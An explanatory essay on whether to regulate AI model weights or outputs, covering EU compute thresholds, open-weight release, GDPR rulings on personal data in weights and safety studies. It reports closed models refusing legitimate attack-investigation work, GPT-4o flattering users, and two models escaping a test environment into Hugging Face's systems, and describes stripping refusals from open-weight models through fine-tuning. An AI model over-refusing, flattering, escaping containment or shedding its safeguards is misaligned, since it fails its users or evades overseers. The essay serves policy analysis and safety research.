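# Regulating AI Model Weights or Regulating AI Outputs: How Jurisdictions Differ and What It Means for Safety

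## Weights, systems and outputs, and where a rule can attach

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those numbers, they are enough to run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell the use of them. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and change it. Authorities in the European Union, Germany, Britain, the United States and China have chosen different things to regulate. Some rules attach duties to making, holding, exporting or publishing weights. Others cover what a running product outputs, such as an abusive image or a stranger's home address. A few limit who may use a model, or place duties on the company that develops it.

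The choice of where to attach a rule matters most once weights are public. A rule about a product depends on a company that runs the product and can change it, whereas thousands of people may be running a published model, most of them unknown to its developer. A rule about the weights can apply earlier, but it also affects researchers and small firms with no bad intentions, and it has to be based on a forecast of harm.

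### The model and the system

A language model's weights are mostly large tables of numbers. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with random weights. The software predicts the next token of an existing text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain a great deal about grammar, chemistry and programming, though a given fact can rarely be traced to a single number. Sometimes they also contain passages of the training text that a user can recover nearly intact, which is known as memorisation.

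To use a model's weights, someone has to load them, give them input and pass on the result, and most companies add much more. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" badly blurred. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters (another word for weights) plus the architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and anything else the builder connects to them.

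By that test, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a company places before every conversation, belongs to the system, as does a database that the product searches for facts. An adapter, a small add-on file of extra trained numbers, belongs to the model because it changes how the model computes. Filters that block dangerous questions or answers are harder to classify because they sit in the system, but many contain trained parameters of their own. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line in recital 97, which treats models as components that become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface.

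Companies build safeguards against harmful use into both the model's weights and the system around it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights, and they add filters, account checks and monitoring to the system. A person who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards trained into the model.

### From training to a harmful output

Suppose a company trains a language model called Alder, with 100 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens of text. The training takes months and thousands of specialised chips. At two bytes per weight, the finished file is about 200 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

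Lawmakers who want a rule to reach only the largest models need a measure of size, and many use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into the training. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the usual estimate. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice that, so another four. Hence:

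training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²², operations. That is slightly below the 10²³ threshold that the Commission uses as its main sign that a model generating text or speech is "general-purpose", and far below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds heavier duties. Alder, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, is just above the higher threshold.

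Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, explain why a rule might count training operations when the worry is about what a model can do. They argue that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, that outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with cost and, loosely, with ability. They concede that the link to ability has weakened, because developers now gain a lot from other techniques, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

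Before anyone has used Alder, a rule can attach to its weights or to its developer. A rule on weights would require whoever makes a file above some threshold to test it, report it or guard it against theft. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the standing debate as one between regulating models and regulating their uses, and rejects both in favour of statutes that cover large AI developers as such. Such a statute would impose duties on the company because of the kind of company it is, so a hobbyist with a copy of Alder would have none.

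The company first offers Alder through hosted access, using a website and a programming interface (API). A customer's question goes to the company's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Because the customer never holds the weights, the company keeps control of the model. It can turn customers away, filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and replace the model quickly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

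When the company hosts Alder, a government can also regulate access by telling the company which customers or countries it may serve. It can regulate outputs as well, by holding the company responsible for what Alder produces or how the product is used. The company can comply, though imperfectly, since people do misuse hosted models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that customers who fine-tune a model through a company's own API can override its safeguards too.

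A year later the company publishes Alder's weights on a model hub, a website where developers share models. Such a release is usually "open-weight" rather than fully "open source", because the developer keeps the training data and training code. Developers can also widen access in stages before publishing the weights. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that wrote the risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

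People have good reasons to download a model's weights. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect, or study its inner workings, for which an API is often not enough. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes another use, investigating a cyberattack. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The closed models that Hugging Face first tried for its investigation refused much of the work, because requests to analyze an attack resembled requests to launch one. Hugging Face then used a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which did the work.

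A company that releases a model's weights can't take them back. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same firm with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss-120b, but existing copies would still work. A hub can delete its page for a model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that deters many casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms restrain users even less. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

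Publication is therefore a natural point to apply a rule on weights, and the last point at which such a rule can stop the file from spreading. After publication, limiting access to the company's own service no longer prevents anyone from using Alder.

Then a stranger downloads Alder and fine-tunes it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Most fine-tuning is innocent. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists both makers of commercial products and individuals working alone among the people who modify models. But this stranger trains Alder on examples of a model obeying dangerous requests until it stops refusing them, then uploads the result under a new name.

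A threshold set in training operations is a poor way to catch this. Erben and colleagues work through one round of further training on a model with 405 billion parameters, meant to bring its answers closer to people's preferences. It took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ used in the original training. The average gain on tests was small, but they warn that methods that use so little compute can sharply improve particular abilities, possibly the ones a regulator worries about. A rule on weights therefore has to specify whether the altered Alder is a new model and, if so, whether the stranger now has the duties that the company had for the old one.

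Finally, someone else who could not fine-tune a model downloads the altered one and has it write a program that locks a clinic's patient records. Tse and colleagues consider this hand-over more important than any single group's skill, because once one capable team has stripped the safeguards and republished the model, ordinary users only have to run it. They add that the largest models still require substantial hardware and expertise, so for now much of the danger comes from well-resourced groups.

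A rule on outputs applies here because extorting a clinic is a crime. But the police have to find the culprit, and there is no provider they could order to install a filter. The situation is different when someone runs a product. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model was inherently capable of producing such text. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at what the developers had added (altered system prompts, safety constraint settings and conversation design), so it could convict them without deciding anything about the weights.

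### How to compare the rules

A rule can make people safer in four ways that matter for the choice between weights and outputs. It can prevent grave misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, where punishment afterwards comes too late. It can preserve the ability to correct a fault after release, as OpenAI corrected one in GPT-4o. It can make someone responsible for modified models, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no settled answer on this point. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model has passed between many parties in several countries. Finally, a rule can protect people whose details were in the training text or whose faces appear in fabricated pictures, even if they have never used the model.

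These goals do not always favour the same rule. A ban on publishing Alder's weights would make grave misuse harder and let the company keep repairing its model, but it would do nothing for a person whose address the hosted version gives out. A duty to block that address would help that person but would not stop someone from designing a pathogen on a private machine. A rule that keeps weights private also keeps them from the hospital and the university, not only from the extortionist.

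An export licence and a data-protection order have little in common on the page. Six questions make them comparable:

- What triggers the duty: a file, a customer, a product, an output, or the size of a company?
- Who bears it: the original developer, the hub, the person who modified the model, or the user?
- When does it apply: before training, before release, or only after harm?
- What changes when the developer publishes the weights? Some lawmakers see a reason for stricter duties, others for an exemption.
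- What changes when somebody else modifies them?
- Can anyone actually carry out the remedy?

The last question is easy to neglect because an order can seem complete when it isn't. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because it saw no proper legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The order applied to the service, which returned after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. But Sun and colleagues note that the company never publicly clarified whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training. OpenAI ran the service itself, so the order could restrict it. If OpenAI had already published the weights, the same order would not have stopped downloaded copies from running.

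## What happens to safeguards once weights can be downloaded

Most company measures against misuse depend, as the Italian order did, on someone running the service. The provider's filters, monitoring and account bans do not apply to downloaded weights, and the provider cannot withdraw them. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards that came from training, mainly its tendency to refuse certain requests and any gaps in what it learned.

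Developers can offset the loss of safeguards a little. Some publish a filter alongside the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues think it is worthwhile because it prevents accidents, deters unskilled abusers and gives small firms something to build on. Developers can also publish a corrected version of a faulty model, but firms that built products on the old one have to choose to adopt it. Labelling also becomes less reliable, because someone running a private copy can leave out the hidden mark that a hosted service can add to every picture it produces.

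The safety case for regulating weights therefore depends on how long trained-in safeguards last and how much harm a person could do with a model that has lost them. Researchers have tried to measure both.

### How long refusals last

Companies usually teach a model to refuse requests near the end of training, after it has learned from most of its training text. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge needed to answer mostly stays in the weights. Further training can undo the refusals, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

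Researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to make safeguards survive such changes, a quality they call tamper resistance. The inventors of a defence often report that it holds through thousands of training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. Casper and colleagues looked at tests by outsiders and found that the best defences had lasted only several hundred steps.

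One problem is that every team tests its defence differently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, since a real attacker would also keep trying. They scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

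They also counted an alteration only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, a condition that earlier tests often lacked. Without that limit, the results can overstate the danger. One model, altered as far as possible, agreed to nearly everything, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it little use to a criminal.

Even with the condition, every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. The team then applied seven published defences to three models, and most made little difference. The best-performing hardened model lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with roughly 0.45 for the undefended original. Some defences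 did work against a deliberately weak attack, in one case cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

Refusals in a published model will stop a casual user, and perhaps an attacker who makes little effort. I would not want a regulator to count on them for more than that. Hossain and colleagues conclude that existing defences give no durable protection, but their benchmark covers only defences based on refusal, and the most promising alternative does not rely on refusal.

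### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned a dangerous subject, someone who removes its refusals still has to teach it that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea for biology. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what the team had removed from the training text. A search for terms connected with dangerous biology first cleared more than 90% of documents. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, between 8% and 9.4%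 of documents. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that is close to the dangerous kind. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

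The team then tried to put the knowledge back through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered subjects, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the best of those later defences.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks required little computation in absolute terms. Each took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. By the formula in the previous section, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/1,800 of the computation used in the original training. An attacker could use a hundred times as much without coming near the EU's compute threshold for people who modify models. O'Brien and colleagues hope that obtaining the text will be a bigger obstacle than the computation.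 Experts spent over $200,000 assembling the harmless stand-in documents and questions, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. That seems plausible for an amateur but much less so for a state laboratory, and the paper leaves the question to future work.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using a textbook that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. The team found this weakness themselves. They wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A second defence, added after training, made the models fail these questions even with the abstract in the prompt, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

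O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and fitting the pieces together. Casper and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field is worse at searching for information about it than a model competent in that field.

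Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It appears to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but other teams that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text got models that were no more robust, and sometimes less. Computer security is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. All the main results come from models that were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and even more so by those of late 2026.

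### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing a model, a developer can also test how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The team altered the model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first made a version that refused almost nothing and kept its abilities. Then they trained it to perform as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking. They did not release the altered models.

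The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

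The hacking results were weaker. Training the model on 264 exercises like those in student and hobbyist competitions improved it little. In five simulated computer networks, neither the altered model nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most failures were unrelated to security. The model used its time poorly, mishandled its tools or stopped too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

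OpenAI filtered harmful biology out of gpt-oss's training text and also roughly halved several biological datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. I think this side result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a body of text leaves a great deal to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. But Casper and colleagues warn that developers seldom publish enough about their filters for a proper comparison.

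The main result also warrants caution because a company was judging its own product, partly with its own tests. Wallace and colleagues concede that better data or tools might have elicited more capability from the model. They did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Still, testing a model after hostile training is the right approach when anyone can change its weights, because a test of the model as released mostly measures refusals. Casper and colleagues, publishing in 2026, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

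The test found that one open-weight model, in August 2025, was no more dangerous than a closed model of the same year. It does not establish the same for later models, because by the summer of 2026 the best open-weight models were matching closed models much stronger than that one.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in one field, computer security. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested two open-weight models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It then looked for closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

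It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest are ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest call for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI gives details of one range, which has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model's result is an average over ten runs.

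| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber range | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI summarizes this as a lag of four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, better than it fits DeepSeek's. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

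Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate that open models are about 5.7 months behind. For general capabilities, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a given skill, their providers can watch for abuse, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the skill without a provider monitoring them. The safeguards in the two open-weight models hardly hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers bypassed its refusals with little effort. Price was not a major obstacle either, since a full run on the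 cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

I would treat the figure as a good estimate of something that is changing. It is based on two models and one field. The simulated networks had no defenders. AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true ability is probably a little higher. We also can't use the figure to predict how soon open-weight models will match the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability AISI had seen.

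### The marginal-risk reply

Defenders of open release can accept nearly all of this, including that a stranger can strip the safeguards from a published model, and still object that what matters is how much new harm becomes possible. Tse and colleagues, who take this idea of marginal risk from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and others, argue that publishing a model adds very little danger if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. The comparison should include search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models and closed models. It should also include the benefits to cybersecurity defenders, such as Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion.

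Much of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that it would add little to what people could already get from other models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The comparison with o3 is a version of the same argument, since people sometimes trick closed models into giving forbidden help. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a persistent attacker might extract from it.

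The reply is good, and it rules out some weak arguments for restriction. Showing that an altered model will answer a dangerous question proves little if the answer is also in a library. But I see two problems with using this comparison as the only test.

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is slightly unfair because it treats the closed models' safeguards as though they had already failed. Someone who tricks a hosted model has to do so again for each question, while the provider may be watching and can close the account. Someone with an altered copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to keep tricking it, and no provider can monitor them or cut off their access. A shorter lag between closed and open-weight models means that an open-weight release adds less to what the best closed models can already do, but also that people can use that ability unmonitored sooner.

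The other problem is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model makes a certain kind of attack 5% easier than the last did. No single release looks alarming, and each developer can truthfully point to a rival's model that is nearly as capable. But after ten releases the attack is 63% easier. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to weigh absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of modest increases doesn't make open-weight models dangerous. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

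Neither problem defeats the basic idea, which even critics of open release need to explain what a restriction would achieve. In practice, though, few people measure marginal risk. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have. The American proposals of 2026 rest on evidence with the same gap.

### A trial with novices

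*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, conducted in a physical laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The providers' safety classifiers were off, which brings the experiment closer to the conditions of an open-weight model.

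The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course in using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

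On the study's main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In growing cells, one of the three tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

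The headline result makes it unlikely that those models have a very large effect on novices like these, but it isn't strong enough to prove that the danger is imaginary. The trial was planned on the expectation that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

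I expect some of this to carry over to the models of late 2026, because part of the difficulty lay in the participants and the work. Beginners could not always tell a wrong answer from a right one, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of what they were doing, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These obstacles will probably shrink slowly, since a better model does not give its user manual skill.

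The models caused other failures. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models are likely to make fewer of these errors, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that had already reduced them by the time they published. According to AISI, models also now beat experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, though the trial gives reason not to assume that high test scores mean success at the bench.

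The models in the trial are also dated compared with what anyone can now download. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, performs like closed models released three to six months after the trial ended, at least in computer security. The trial did not include trained biologists, who can judge a model's suggestions and may gain more from them than beginners do. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

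## Hamburg and the European Data Protection Board on personal data in weights

A published model can also harm people who have never used it, for example by revealing a home address that was in its training text. In the European Union, such people can invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person and counts even storing it as "processing". Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the "controller". A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must respond when people ask to see, correct or erase their data.

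The GDPR therefore applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. If they do, every company that keeps a copy of Alder has a controller's duties towards people in the training text, and an authority can order the company to delete the file. If they don't, the GDPR still covers the training and the inputs and outputs of any product that uses Alder. In July 2024, the data protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, took the position that weights do not contain personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, decided that weights can contain personal data and that a developer who denies it must produce evidence.

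### Hamburg's argument

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* is a discussion paper about language models themselves, rather than the chatbots built around them. It begins by showing how text is split into tokens, using the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). OpenAI's software for GPT-3 splits the sentence into eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. None of these is specific to Mia Müller, since "ogen" also ends "personenbezogen" ("relating to a person") and "gel" can begin "gelb" ("yellow").

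After training, the model's weights reflect which word pieces tend to follow which. In some contexts, "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü", which would make "Müller" more likely than "Mühe" (effort). The commissioner regards this as a pattern in the German language, not as information about a woman called Müller. In the commissioner's view, training turns details about people into general patterns, and the model generates each answer instead of looking it up.

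The legal argument relies on earlier judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about internet addresses, exam answers, an official memo on an applicant's right to residence, vehicle identification numbers and a coded string that records a user's advertising choices. In the commissioner's reading, each of these stands for a particular person or something that belongs to one. A vehicle number, for instance, leads to a car and then to its owner. The commissioner argues that tokens and the numerical relations between them have no targeted link to anyone, so they don't "relate" to a person as the GDPR requires.

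The commissioner knew that researchers had recovered training text, including personal details, from language models, but doubted that this changed the legal conclusion. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and recovering real training data usually takes a deliberate attack. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court counted only means of identification that are legal and don't require disproportionate effort. One research team had spent $200 on the 25 million queries for its attack, but the commissioner replied that this figure excluded the experts' time and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of training text. Defeating a developer's protections might also be a crime in Germany.

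From this the commissioner draws three theses:

1. Storing a language model is not processing personal data, because the model contains none. An AI system that uses the model must still comply with the GDPR, particularly in its outputs.
2. People's rights to access, correction and erasure do not extend to the model. They do extend to the system's inputs and outputs.
3. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must comply with the GDPR while doing so, but a violation at that stage does not make it unlawful to use the model later.

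So if a company's chatbot says something false about a customer, the customer can demand that the company correct it, but not that the weights be changed. If an outside developer trained the chatbot's model unlawfully, that developer alone is responsible for the violation. Chatbots are still subject to the law, and the commissioner tells organisations that run a model on their own servers to adopt the developer's safeguards and add their own filters against attempts to extract training data.

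### Does the argument hold?

The paper cites guidance from October 2023 in which the Danish authority took a view similar to the commissioner's. The guidance compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but no longer contains the data itself.

But the argument about fragments would also imply that a text file recording the name "Mia Müller" holds no personal data, since the file stores only bytes that also occur in millions of other files. The file is personal data because software can turn those bytes back into her name. The commissioner answers a similar objection, which compares weights to encrypted text, by saying that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore all of a model's training data.

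Simple arithmetic supports this. At roughly four bytes per token, Alder's 20 trillion tokens come to about 80 terabytes of text. The weights take up 200 gigabytes, or 1/400 of that, so they cannot contain most of the text word for word. But an address takes up only a few dozen bytes. If the model can reproduce someone's address, that person is not protected by the loss of the other text, and the GDPR covers information about a single person as well as whole collections. Courts in Munich and London have since faced a similar question about copies of copyrighted works.

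The argument about effort is better, because the Court considers how hard it is to identify someone. However, the answer can change with the attacker's tools and who has access to the model.

### The EDPB's test for anonymity

The Irish authority put the question to the EDPB in September 2024, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, so it carries more weight than Hamburg's discussion paper, although it does not bind the courts.

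The EDPB rejects the step Hamburg's argument depends on, holding that information can relate to a person even when its technical form hides the connection. Personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. If someone can extract that data by reasonable means, the model is not anonymous and the GDPR applies.

The board does not hold that all weights contain personal data. Some models clearly do, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person in order to imitate their voice. For models with no such purpose, the authorities have to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

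- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authority has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or someone else. That includes the cost and time an attempt would take, what other information the person might have, current and developing technology, and the possibility that the model leaks. Restricted access can help the developer's case, so an authority might reach one conclusion about a model that only a company's employees can use and another about a model anyone can download.

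Each of the two likelihoods must be "insignificant" for any person whose data went into the training. The board sets no figure, and its wording allows two readings. Suppose Alder's training text has details about ten million people, and an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of recovering those of any particular person. Each person's risk is tiny. But the attacker should expect to recover the details of ten people, and if the chances are independent, the probability of recovering at least one person's is

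1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995%

An authority that considers each person separately could call Alder anonymous, but one that fails a model if even one person's data can be recovered from it almost certainly could not. Few large language models trained on the open web would pass under the stricter reading.

### What a developer has to show

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must support the claim with evidence. The EDPB wants authorities to examine which sources the developer chose, what personal data it removed before training, and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation. One such method is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. The board also wants authorities to consider measures that make the model less likely to reveal personal data in its answers, but warns that these may offer no protection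 against someone with direct access to the model.

The developer's file should ideally contain:

- any assessment of the risks to people's data, or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer;
- the protective measures for each source of training data, with web addresses;
- the ratio of training data to parameters, which for Alder is 200 tokens per weight;
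- reports of simulated attacks, including who carried them out, when, how and with what results;
- what the developer told the organisations that use the model about the remaining risks.

Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the documents don't convince the authority that the developer took effective measures, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even before any personal data has leaked.

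France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned this into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says that a developer that trains on personal data must always analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model, and in most cases must also test it with attacks. Warning signs include duplicated records, which a model tends to memorise first, and rare ones, such as those of patients from a thinly populated area. In one example, a developer trains a language model on huge text collections taken from the internet and used unchanged, and the CNIL concludes that the developer must run the attacks.

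The CNIL also allows for a position between these two. If a company puts a model that is not anonymous inside a system with strong protections against extraction, and attacks on the whole system fail, using the system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the GDPR still applies to the model.

### When the training was unlawful

Hamburg's third thesis treats the lawfulness of training a model separately from the lawfulness of everything done with it afterwards. The EDPB describes three scenarios, in which the effect of unlawful training depends on whether personal data remains in the model and on who uses the model next.

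In the first, data remains in the model and the company that trained it also deploys it. The authority decides case by case how far the original violation affects the later use. Many companies rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own purposes against the interests of the people concerned. The unlawful training counts against them in that balance.

In the second case, personal data remains in the model but another organisation deploys it. That organisation should first check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, for instance by asking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The greater the risk to the people whose data is in the model, the more thorough the check should be.

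In the third scenario, the developer trained the model unlawfully but anonymized it before anyone deployed it. If the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation should not affect its use. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users enter. The board reaches Hamburg's result only in this scenario, based on evidence about the particular model, whereas Hamburg reaches it for language models in general.

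Authorities can respond to unlawful training with a fine or a temporary restriction. They can also order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the training data. If that is impossible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as the measure is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. National law can go further, and the board mentions an Italian rule against using data processed in violation of data protection law.

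### A hospital downloads Alder

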